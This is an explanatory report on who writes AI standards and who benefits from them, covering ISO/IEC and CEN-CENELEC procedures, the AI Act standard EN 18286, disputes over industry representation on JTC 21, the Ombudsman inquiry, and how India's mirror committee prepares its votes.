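# Participation in AI standards bodies: who writes the rules and who gains

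## How an AI standard is written and how it gains force

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing, describing or managing something. Thanks to standards, a bolt from one factory fits a nut from another, and a hospital can expect the same safety checks from every maker of infusion pumps. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover, for example, how a company assesses a system's risks, checks its training data or keeps logs. Some newer texts define formats for connecting AI agents (systems that take actions through other software) to tools, or for attaching a record of origin to a photograph.

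Standards bodies write many AI standards by an agreed procedure. The international bodies ISO and IEC share a subcommittee on AI, SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The members of all four are national bodies, such as BSI for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany, AFNOR for France and ANSI for the United States. Companies, ministries, universities and consumer groups take part mostly through these national bodies. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on standards for much of its practical detail. The Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, and the people who draft the standards have some say in what the law costs and whom it protects.

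### From proposal to published text

The ISO/IEC Directives (21st edition, 2026) set out the procedure for writing an international standard. It starts with a new work item proposal, which a national body, a committee or certain non-profit organisations in liaison with the committee may submit. A company cannot submit one in its own name. The proposer nominates a project leader and should supply a first working draft, or at least an outline. This gives the proposer an early advantage, because later participants are commenting on a text someone else wrote. National bodies vote on the proposal, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must also promise to provide experts.

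A working group of those experts then writes successive working drafts. Once they agree, the committee circulates a committee draft to the national bodies and must answer every comment it receives. The national bodies then comment and vote on an enquiry draft. If the committee makes technical changes after that, the national bodies vote again on a final draft, which they can accept or reject but not change. A project that has not reached this last vote within 36 months lapses, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year.

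The European procedure, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), broadly resembles the international one. It starts with a search for international work that could serve as the European text, and agreements with ISO and IEC let the European and international bodies develop and approve one document in parallel. JTC 21 therefore adopts texts from SC 42 where it can and, according to CEN-CENELEC, writes its own where European law or needs require them. The larger difference is that national bodies must generally adopt the finished European standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

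| Stage | ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| New work item | Normally a 12-week ballot; four or five members promise experts | At least five members commit to take part |
| Working drafts | Experts in a working group seek consensus | Experts in a working group seek consensus |
| Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks of comments | The committee receives successive working drafts; no fixed period |
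| Enquiry | 12-week vote with comments | 12 weeks of public comment and a vote; 4 more weeks on request |
| Final vote (skipped if the enquiry led to no technical change) | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| National adoption | Optional | Compulsory as a rule, normally within six months |

EN 18286 was the first standard for the AI Act to complete this process. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must run. The European Commission ordered a set of AI standards in May 2023. A working group of JTC 21 wrote the draft, CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), which went to enquiry on 30 October 2025. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue record of CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the adoption date as 12 July.

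About 29 months passed between the Commission's order and the enquiry, and fewer than nine between the enquiry and adoption. Much of the early time went on deciding what to write. The Joint Research Centre's 2024 brief for the Commission, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, reported that committee members had often struggled to agree on new work items and their scope, and that this had caused delays. An organisation that joins when the draft opens for public comment is too late to take part in those discussions.

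The comment period may also be less useful than it looks. DIN (2026) invited comments on the German edition from 20 February to 20 April 2026 and sold the draft for €149.80 or more. An eight-week formal vote that closed on 11 June would have opened in mid-April, so comments sent to DIN in the last days of the comment period probably came too late to change the European text.

### The editor, the convenor and the national body

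The editor keeps the draft and has the least formal power of the three. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a project editor updates the text as the working group instructs. But a group often agrees on a point before anyone has worded it, so whoever writes the sentence has some discretion.

A convenor chairs the working group. According to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide for committee officers, the convenor evaluates, with the group's agreement, whether the experts have reached consensus before the draft moves up to the committee. The committee's chair then makes a similar judgment about its members. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, which interests are concerned and whether their opposition is sustained.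 Opponents can appeal, but they have no veto. The officers therefore have considerable discretion, though the same rules require them to set aside their national positions.

The national body appoints experts to the working group, submits the country's comments and casts its vote. It settles its position in a mirror committee, a national group that follows the work of the international or European committee. It must give reasons for a negative vote, and it may not make a yes vote conditional on others accepting its amendments. The experts it appoints sit in a personal capacity. A software company's engineer nominated by DIN, for example, formally represents neither the company nor Germany. In practice the separation is looser, as CEN-CENELEC advise experts to know their national positions to reduce the risk that members later reject the draft. A company that wants a particular clause can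 therefore argue for it both in the working group, which drafts the standard, and in the mirror committee, which decides the national vote.

### Standards, frameworks and specifications

Some influential texts on AI do not go through these votes. A public agency that writes a government framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may consult widely but decides the final content itself. A consortium, a group of companies and others with its own membership rules, writes specifications and can revise them as quickly as those rules permit. A consortium's text can later become official, because ISO and IEC may adopt an outside organisation's document as a "Publicly Available Specification" after a single eight-week ballot. The adopted specification expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another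 kind of document.

Formal standards can gain force through EU law in a way that other kinds of standards cannot, by becoming harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI adopts to support a piece of legislation, after the European Commission asks for it in a standardisation request. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must take its product to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof onto public authorities. A provider may comply in some other way, but it must then show that its product meets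 the requirements without the help of that presumption.

A standard carries the presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC announced the quality management standard EN 18286 on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), but the standard took legal effect on 14 October, when, according to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal. The presumption covers only Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A provider that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption about the quality of its data or about human oversight, for which the Commission has requested other standards. An annex to each harmonised standard maps its clauses to the articles of the law.

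According to the JRC brief, documents that contain only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. A participant who persuades the group to replace "shall" with "should" therefore changes what a provider must do to claim that presumption. Commission officials attend JTC 21 meetings to watch for gaps between the draft and the law, but they do not take part in the drafting.

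A government framework is not binding until a legislature writes it into a statute or a public buyer makes it a condition of a tender. If a ministry requires every bidder to document its use of the AI RMF, for example, the voluntary framework becomes compulsory for anyone who wants the contract. Formal standards can become binding in the same way. The Commission's codes of practice under the AI Act, including one for general-purpose AI models, help companies comply but carry no presumption of conformity.

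Consortium specifications mostly spread through compatibility. An agent protocol, for example, is a shared format that agents use to connect to tools, data or one another. A developer adopts one because the tools its customers want already use it, and each new adopter makes it a little harder for the next developer to choose something else. No official has to approve the text, and a company outside the consortium cannot oppose it through a national vote.

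### How a participant captures value

Capturing value from a standard means benefiting from its content or its timing. AI standards allow this in five main ways.

The plainest way a company gains from a standard is through lower compliance costs, when the text matches what it already does. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 has annexes that match its clauses to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, so a company that already follows either can reuse part of its paperwork. A company also gains compatibility if other firms adopt the protocol it built its agent around, because the agent can then reach their tools without new engineering work. Patents can also bring in revenue. ISO and IEC allow a standard to require patented technology in exceptional cases, provided that the holder offers licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory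 terms, so a company whose patented watermark became compulsory could collect a fee from every firm that implemented it.

Others earn money from the standard itself. BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV advertise certification services beside a catalogue entry for EN 18286, and every requirement an auditor can check is potential business for them. BSI is also the British national standards body and has a vote on European standards.

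The fifth channel is delay. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers postponed the duties on high-risk systems, citing the late preparation of standards. This let a seller of hiring software put off the expense of meeting those duties. The seller gained that time whether or not it had sent anyone to a standards meeting, and its gain does not show that anyone slowed the work on purpose. The same caution applies to compliance costs. A standard may suit a firm because the firm's experts shaped the text, or because the drafters wrote down what most competent firms were already doing.

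### What would show that participation made a difference

Showing that a participant influenced a standard takes two kinds of evidence. The first traces a change in the text to that participant through a dated comment or proposed clause, the committee's response, and the drafts before and after. The second is a reason to think the text would have been different without the participant. This is harder to establish because nobody can observe the standard the committee would otherwise have written. Useful indirect evidence includes an earlier draft that took a different direction, a parallel text from a committee where the participant was absent, or a record that no one else had asked for the change. A national body that submitted the same amendment as six others has a weak claim to have influenced the text.

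Attendance satisfies neither half of the test. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 "from the beginning", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and pressed for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability. The enquiry draft has an annex on consulting affected people about their fundamental rights, but some such passage would probably have appeared whoever took part, because protecting those rights is one of the AI Act's objectives and the Commission would have looked for them when it reviewed the standard. ANEC may well have improved the wording, but its presence alone doesn't show that it did.

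Funding and titles also don't prove that someone shaped a standard's text. According to the European Commission, StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts. In its entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the programme lists one of its fellows, Christian Grafenauer, as a convenor. A convenor can affect how a discussion goes, but a list of office-holders doesn't show which sentences of EN 18286 differ as a result.

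Participants can also influence a standard in ways that its published drafts don't show, for example by talking a working group out of a testing requirement before anyone drafts it. Outsiders mostly can't see the records that might reveal this, because CEN-CENELEC advise against releasing working documents to anyone outside the bodies that cooperate in their work. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, who as European Ombudswoman investigates complaints about the EU's institutions, pressed the Commission on this secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request. Until outsiders can read the comments and the replies to them, most accounts of who shaped a European AI standard will depend on what participants say happened.

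## Who sits on the European committee for the AI Act standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts on JTC 21. The committee keeps one behind a login, but it shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. Outsiders have therefore had to estimate how many of the people drafting standards for the AI Act work for companies that the Act will regulate. Two estimates from 2025 conflict. A campaign group estimated that corporations and consultancies made up more than half of the members it could identify, while in the committee's own survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. Both may be right, because the shares depend heavily on how one classifies consultants.

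### Two counts of the membership

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, identified 143 people as members of JTC 21. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations on the committee's name. They also included people whom other users' posts clearly described as taking part, and found a few more through material such as speakers' profiles. They classed 54 of the 143 (38%) as representing corporations, 24 consultancies, 23 academia and think tanks, and 13 civil society. Corporations and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55%. The remaining 29 people, a fifth of the sample, are in none of the four groups.

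Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that it could not confirm every claimed membership and that it missed members who never mention the committee online. It saw no reason to expect some kinds of members to report themselves more than others. That seems too confident, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a commercial reason to advertise a seat on JTC 21 that a ministry official lacks.

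The sample was also incomplete. The European Commission, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), put the number of registered experts at more than 200. With exactly 200 experts, including all 143 people in the sample, the 78 people from corporations and consultancies would make up 39% of the committee if none of the 57 missing experts worked for such firms, and 68% if all of them did. The true share was probably well inside that range. The Commission accepted in the same response that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though it had no official figures.

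In February 2026 the European Commission described the committee differently than it had a year earlier. It told the European Ombudsman that more than half of JTC 21's experts came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independents. It based this on a questionnaire about the experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represent, which the committee's task group on inclusiveness launched on 14 March 2025. The Commission gave no percentages, response rate or definitions, and the results are on a closed platform.

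Part of the difference could be real, if more civil society experts joined after the first count. Experts who care about diversity may also have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. But the classification of consultants could reverse the majority on its own. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as corporate because they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Its sources also suggested that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. A consultant answering a questionnaire might honestly tick "independent". The table groups the same 143 people both ways.

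| Group | Consultants counted with corporations | Consultants counted as independents |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate side | 78 (55%) | 54 (38%) |
| Academia, think tanks, civil society and any independents | 36 (25%) | 60 (42%) |
| People outside the four groups | 29 (20%) | 29 (20%) |

If the consultants are counted as independents, the corporate side no longer has a majority. The non-corporate side has a majority if at least 12 of the remaining 29 people are, for example, public officials or independent experts. This is only an illustration. The survey's categories are not public, so outsiders can't tell how the consultants were classified.

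The count gives less support to another claim in *Bias baked in*, that the largest technology companies dominate the committee. More than half of the 54 corporate representatives worked for European firms, most of which had one person there. Nearly a quarter, or about 13, worked for US corporations, which is roughly the number civil society had. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. That is a strong presence for five companies, but it is about a tenth of the sample.

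The evidence for dominance comes mainly from interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standardisation, several of them anonymous. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert defend a comment from a colleague at the same company who represented another country. Speakers are identified in meetings only by name and country, so a convenor judging whether a group agrees could mistake several voices from one firm for broad international support.

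A company can also influence the draft with very few people. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it. If the group builds on that text, the company can comply with the finished standard cheaply, while its competitors will have to adjust. This account is believable and fits the advantage that the formal rules give to whoever supplies a first draft. But apart from the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 and its notion of risk, the interviewees linked these tactics to few specific passages in a standard.

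### What the confidentiality rules cover

CEN-CENELEC's rule against passing working documents to outsiders covers drafts and comments, while a code of conduct presented at the start of each meeting protects the identities of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the code as a commitment to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence, which the European Commission supplied to the Ombudsman, applies this commitment only when someone uses information that they received but that does not appear in the official minutes, and allows disclosure if the other person consents.

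That wording seems to leave members free to name one another in other circumstances, and many do so on LinkedIn. But some participants understand the duty much more broadly. One, from a non-profit, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules did not even allow a discussion of who was on the committee. Cautious members have little reason to test the limits, since breaking the code could damage relations with people whose agreement they need.

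Members can read the minutes and attendance lists, but the general public can't. In January 2025 the European Commission gave data protection and copyright as the reasons, and pointed out that anyone interested could register with a national body and ask to take part. Newcomers can get access this way, but it is slow. The same non-profit participant said that getting access to documents had taken nine months. Joining also doesn't help a journalist or researcher who wants to report on the committee, because members have to keep the working documents confidential.

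CEN and CENELEC say they have told the public more about this work than is usual for other standards. JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group, and in autumn 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published an overview of several dozen work items. The inclusiveness task group also reviews a public newsletter with about 500 subscribers. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to draw in more participants by reporting on European and international projects, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official position of the standards bodies. This material can help an organisation decide which project to join, but it does not show who argued for a given clause.

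### Participants without a vote

The European Commission has seven officials registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, all from its digital policy department. Five of them belong to the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is put into practice. According to the Commission, the observers explain the law to the experts and point out problems that could block a standard's citation.

The European Commission's observers can affect the text of the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials, from the digital department and the Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. Under their checklist, for example, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible. The Commission found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.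 The experts drafting a standard have a strong reason to act on such comments, because the Commission will later decide whether to cite it. On legal points, the observers probably have more influence than most of these experts.

The Commission relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess drafts of earlier standards. Ernst & Young has several people on JTC 21 and works for companies in the industry. After Corporate Europe Observatory asked about a possible conflict of interest, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards. The AI Office assesses them instead, with help from the Joint Research Centre.

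Four other non-voting participants have special status under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation. They represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and the EU pays for much of their work. The table shows the average yearly grant that the European Commission reported for each organisation. The grants cover all of their standardisation work, of which AI is only a part.

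| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Holds the convenorship of Working Group 2 |
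| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Follows the work with little part in technical discussion |

Working Group 2 is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so its convenor judges consensus on some of the most important texts for the Act. In a head count, the convenor is just one of more than 200 experts. Small Business Standards, which supplied the convenor, is also hard to classify as "industry" or "civil society", since it receives public money to represent businesses. Convenors have to set aside the interests of the organisation that supplied them, but small firms still have someone in the post who knows what a long list of requirements would cost them.

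The grants total about €4.2 million a year. In an evaluation published in June 2025, the Commission concluded that EU funding mostly offset the four organisations' costs, though they still struggled with long procedures and the expense of taking part. Natalia Giorgi of the ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering its members' feedback while attending the meetings was a full-time job. Hallensleben also said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants, even when the non-profits "mobilise everything they can". Other groups also take part, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and Algorithm Audit. The civil society and independent experts whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed said they were making a positive difference in the working groups.

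The funded organisations have no vote on JTC 21, but neither do companies, because only national bodies vote. The lack of a vote still matters indirectly, because a multinational can join the national body in each country where it has a branch and argue for its position there, while the ETUC or ANEC would need affiliates or allies on the same national committees. In the countries that Corporate Europe Observatory checked, industry far outnumbers civil society on those committees. The funded organisations also have no automatic right to attend the ISO and IEC meetings where some of the source texts originate. Dornier said they would need to double their resources to use such a right.

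### Meetings hosted by companies

JTC 21's national delegations meet in plenary to discuss strategy. Microsoft and the Irish national body, NSAI, jointly hosted a plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. Several academics and people from civil society criticised the sponsorship on LinkedIn, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

The European Commission, when asked whether the Dublin meeting created a conflict of interest, answered that national bodies take turns hosting plenaries and can choose the venue. It added that a university had hosted the next plenary, in Bath. Hosting probably gives a company some goodwill and a chance to talk to delegates between sessions. The Dublin meeting came at a good time for this, because the EU was about to adopt the AI Act and interest in the standards was growing. But Corporate Europe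 Observatory did not connect either meeting to a change in a draft, and a company with several experts on the committee can talk to delegates without hosting.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. Because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, outside the Ombudsman's remit, the complaint was about how the Commission supervises them. It asked the Commission to do four things:

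- publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards;
- make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent;
- make the minutes and working documents of committees and working groups public;
- improve the balance of interests in standard-setting.

The model was the set of rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on legislation and policy.

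European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and requested to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". Anjinho questioned this statement, which she found difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

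The case law consists of two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that the final drafts meet the legal requirements before publishing references to them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the organisations Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know had asked for copies of harmonised standards. The Court ruled that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, even though private organisations write them, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

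The judgments settle who must check a harmonised standard and whether the public may read it once it has legal force. They leave open how detailed the monitoring has to be and whether the public may see the records of how a standard was developed. In a further letter on 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that the Court had taken no position on whether there might be an overriding public interest in disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

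In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the development of a standard, but insisted that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies. It argued that a harmonised standard has no legal effect before it is cited, so drafts, experts' contributions and minutes are not part of EU law and the 2024 judgment does not require their disclosure. It also said it had to refuse access to preparatory content because releasing it would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC.

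The argument about legal effect is sound but limited. By the same reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when it was cited in October 2026, and the Commission now has to disclose the text on request. The public may still have an overriding interest in seeing minutes, even though they are not law. People may have good reason to know who shaped a rule that later binds them, and the Court has yet to weigh that interest against commercial harm. The commercial argument is also stronger for late drafts than for attendance lists. A late draft resembles the standard that national bodies sell, so free access to it could reduce their sales. An attendance list with employers' names would not replace anything they sell, although it would raise questions of data protection.

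Anyone who went to court over such records would also face a practical difficulty. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested the experts' affiliations and the minutes of Working Group 2 in May 2025, the Commission's digital department answered that it did not receive minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the department to reconsider. But according to the European Commission, five officials in the AI Office unit have access to JTC 21's folders on the platform, where the committee uploads its minutes. A court might have to decide whether having access to a document amounts to holding it. Even if the court decided that it does, the names of the experts' employers would remain unavailable unless someone began to record them.

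The European Commission objected to the proposal to borrow the rules for expert groups because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, such a rule would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but a poor answer to the request for disclosure, because members can name their employers or clients without giving up their seats. On publishing the groups' composition, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

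### The decision of November 2026

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that the standards undergo a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. She also noted the Commission's work to increase civil society's part in the process. But she encouraged the Commission to use "the means at its disposal" to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions for doing so, which the summary does not list.

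The finding concerns the Commission's conduct. The summary contains no ruling on whether industry has a majority in JTC 21 and no call for the expert-group rules that Corporate Europe Observatory wanted. The group did obtain some information through the Commission's reply, which made public the number and departments of the Commission's observers, the posts that the funded organisations hold and the general result of the committee's survey. The names of consultants' clients and the minutes stayed private.

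The suggestions do not bind the Commission, but it can act on them. Its order for the AI standards already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured "appropriate representation and effective participation" of the groups concerned. The Commission could ask them to include the number of experts by type of employer, with consultants counted separately, and publish the figures. That would settle most of the disagreement between the two counts without naming anyone. The figures would come too late for people who wanted to follow the drafting of EN 18286, which the Commission had cited six weeks before the Ombudsman's decision.

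## How national delegations prepare their positions

Before a vote in JTC 21 or SC 42, each national body settles its position in its national mirror committee. Outsiders rarely see this stage, but many minutes, agendas and delegate lists from India's national body, the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), are online. Readers can use them to follow a draft from its arrival in India to the debate over it abroad.

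### From a draft to a national vote

A country can join SC 42 as a participating member or as an observer. Participating members must vote on every new proposal, enquiry draft and final draft. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a member that misses a vote gets a reminder, and if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks it becomes an observer for at least a year. An abstention counts as taking part, so a country with no view on a draft can abstain and remain a participating member.

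India is a participating member, and its mirror committee is called LITD 30. When a draft arrives, the committee's secretary, a BIS official, asks members to submit comments well before the international deadline. The agenda for BIS's *Thirty Eighth Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) gave members until 5 November to comment on a draft about verifying AI systems, while SC 42's own deadline was 22 November. Those 17 days leave time to merge overlapping comments and settle conflicting ones. Smaller groups, most of which meet monthly, correspond to SC 42's working groups and recommend what India should say.

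The full committee then decides. On 20 May 2024, according to BIS (2024), LITD 30 approved three final drafts on data quality, confirmed an existing vocabulary for big data and voted against a proposed guide to training models efficiently. The committee asked three members, including an Intel employee, to write the required reasons for the vote against. By September the committee's papers listed the guide as a preliminary item, which suggests that the proposal had failed in its first form. India's vote, one of many, may have helped to stop it.

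A delegation may have only days to settle its comments. On 3 September 2024, eight days before the international vote closed, members discussed a draft on reducing unwanted bias in machine learning, according to the minutes of BIS's *Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024). Sharmistha Dasgupta of the National Informatics Centre, a government IT agency, raised points about bias that enters when people label data or deploy a system. The committee agreed and asked her for exact wording. Other members had one day to send comments and four more to respond to everyone else's. The final version was due on 9 September, after consultation with the chair. A member who was busy that week had little chance to influence India's comments.

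Even in a large committee, the work may fall to a few people. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that in practice about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

### Briefing the delegates

One of the main items at LITD 30's 3 September meeting was SC 42's plenary in Versailles the following month. The committee named 14 delegates, six of whom would attend in person and the rest online. It assigned each delegate to particular meetings, and most to particular drafts. C. Anantaram, who takes part in a personal capacity, would head the delegation. At least eight of the 14 worked for companies, either Indian (Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services) or foreign (Intel, ABB and Samsung).

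The committee also decided what its delegates could agree to. For instance, they could support a contribution from Canada's national body but should not agree to a new group to carry it out.

India had to defend three proposals of its own, on the reliability of AI systems, the quality of generative AI output and the removal of identifying details from training data (de-identification). Experts from other countries had already discussed some of this work in SC 42's groups, and LITD 30's members went over all three proposals again before the plenary. The secretary asked whether the training data proposal should be for a full international standard or a technical specification, a less settled kind of document, and whether it should include other ways of protecting privacy. The proposal that reached the plenary was for a technical specification, and its title mentioned only de-identification.

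The delegates reported back on 16 October, five days after the plenary closed (BIS, *Outcome of 38th Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional committee LITD 30*, 2024). Three weeks later, the Indian group that follows SC 42's work on data went through the international convenor's report and asked members to volunteer for projects (BIS, *Outcome of LITD 30/WG 2 meeting*, 2024).

### Objections in Versailles

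ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists the countries that objected or abstained. SC 42 agreed to put all three Indian proposals to a 12-week ballot, but none of these decisions was unanimous. The United States objected to the proposal on training data. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to the one on reliability, and the same three countries and Germany objected to the one on generative AI output.

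In May, five months before the British objection on reliability, Anantaram had told LITD 30 that British and Chinese experts wanted to rename the proposal "Reliability Assessment of AI Systems", and that everyone in the working group had agreed. India made the change, but the United Kingdom still objected. Experts in a working group speak for themselves, while an objection at a plenary is a national position, so a proposer who satisfies the British expert does not necessarily satisfy the British mirror committee.

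India's proposals survived the objections because decisions at a meeting normally need only a simple majority. They were still a useful warning, since the ballot that followed required approval from two-thirds of the participating members who voted. The table compares what six countries did in Versailles.

| Country | National body | Existing editor posts renewed | New projects sent to ballot with a proposed editor from the country | Objections |
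|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | SAC | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| France | AFNOR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Germany | DIN | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| India | BIS | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | BSI | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| United States | ANSI | 2 | 0 | 4 |

All six new projects had proposed editors from Asia, including one from Japan and one from Korea. The United Kingdom and the United States each objected to four of the six, and Brazil abstained on all of them. The votes don't clearly show a regional split, because the Japanese project drew no objection and the United Kingdom also opposed new timetables for two existing projects with German and Canadian editors. The resolutions don't include reasons, but the British committee may have wanted SC 42 to take on less work and finish it sooner.

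### Resolving comments

Comments on particular sentences are more common than objections to a whole project, and the working group deals with these comments in a comment resolution meeting. A delegate who has only the written comment can do little more than repeat it. Knowing why the mirror committee wanted a sentence lets the delegate accept different wording that serves the same purpose.

A country that dislikes the outcome of comment resolution can ask the group to reconsider. According to the Indian minutes, the resolution meeting for a draft on AI transparency was on 9 September 2024, and reconsideration requests were due by 26 September. In December 2025, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 reported that its experts were working through more than 400 such requests on the European risk management standard. JTC 21 had already decided to impose strict time limits on comment resolution, which favours countries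 whose delegates arrive with replacement text.

National bodies also have some power over the process. If the secretariat of an ISO or IEC committee proposes to advance a committee draft without a meeting, any two participating members can force a discussion by objecting within eight weeks. In Europe, CEN said in its 2025 transparency report that it had replied to all comments from national bodies and taken due account of them, though a reply may reject the comment.

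### How the votes are counted

ISO and IEC now share one rulebook. According to *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026), it took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced the separate supplement that had governed SC 42. A draft international standard must meet two conditions at both the enquiry and the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's rules (2026) also set the European thresholds in pairs. Abstentions do not count toward any of these thresholds.

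| Body | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Two-thirds of the votes of participating members in favour | No more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN | 55% of votes in favour | Countries in favour have 65% of the population of all countries voting |
| CENELEC | Simple majority in favour | 71% of weighted votes in favour |

Suppose that 22 participating members of SC 42 vote for an enquiry draft, eight vote against and four abstain. The draft has 22 of 30 votes (73%), which meets the first condition. But every national body may vote at this stage, whether or not it belongs to SC 42. If four others vote in favour and three against, the total is 11 votes against out of 37, or 30%, and the draft fails.

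A vote against a draft counts only if technical comments come with it. If the last three countries sent none, their votes would be excluded, leaving eight of 34 against (24%), and the draft would pass. A country that wants to stop a standard therefore needs people at home who can write a technical objection before the deadline.

Counting votes is harder when several committees share a project. According to the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), ISO clarified in 2026 that only participating members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds requirement, while members of the other committees count only in the second condition. ISO also reminded each national body that it must coordinate its own mirror committees and submit a single position. If a country's AI committee supports a draft and its certification committee does not, they have to resolve the disagreement before the country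 submits its position.

Delegates have little room to campaign once voting opens. During a ballot, ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC ban formal discussion of the draft in official meetings and the circulation of positions through official IT tools. Delegates can still talk privately, but they have to form most alliances before the ballot starts.

### The 2022 amendment to the EU's rules

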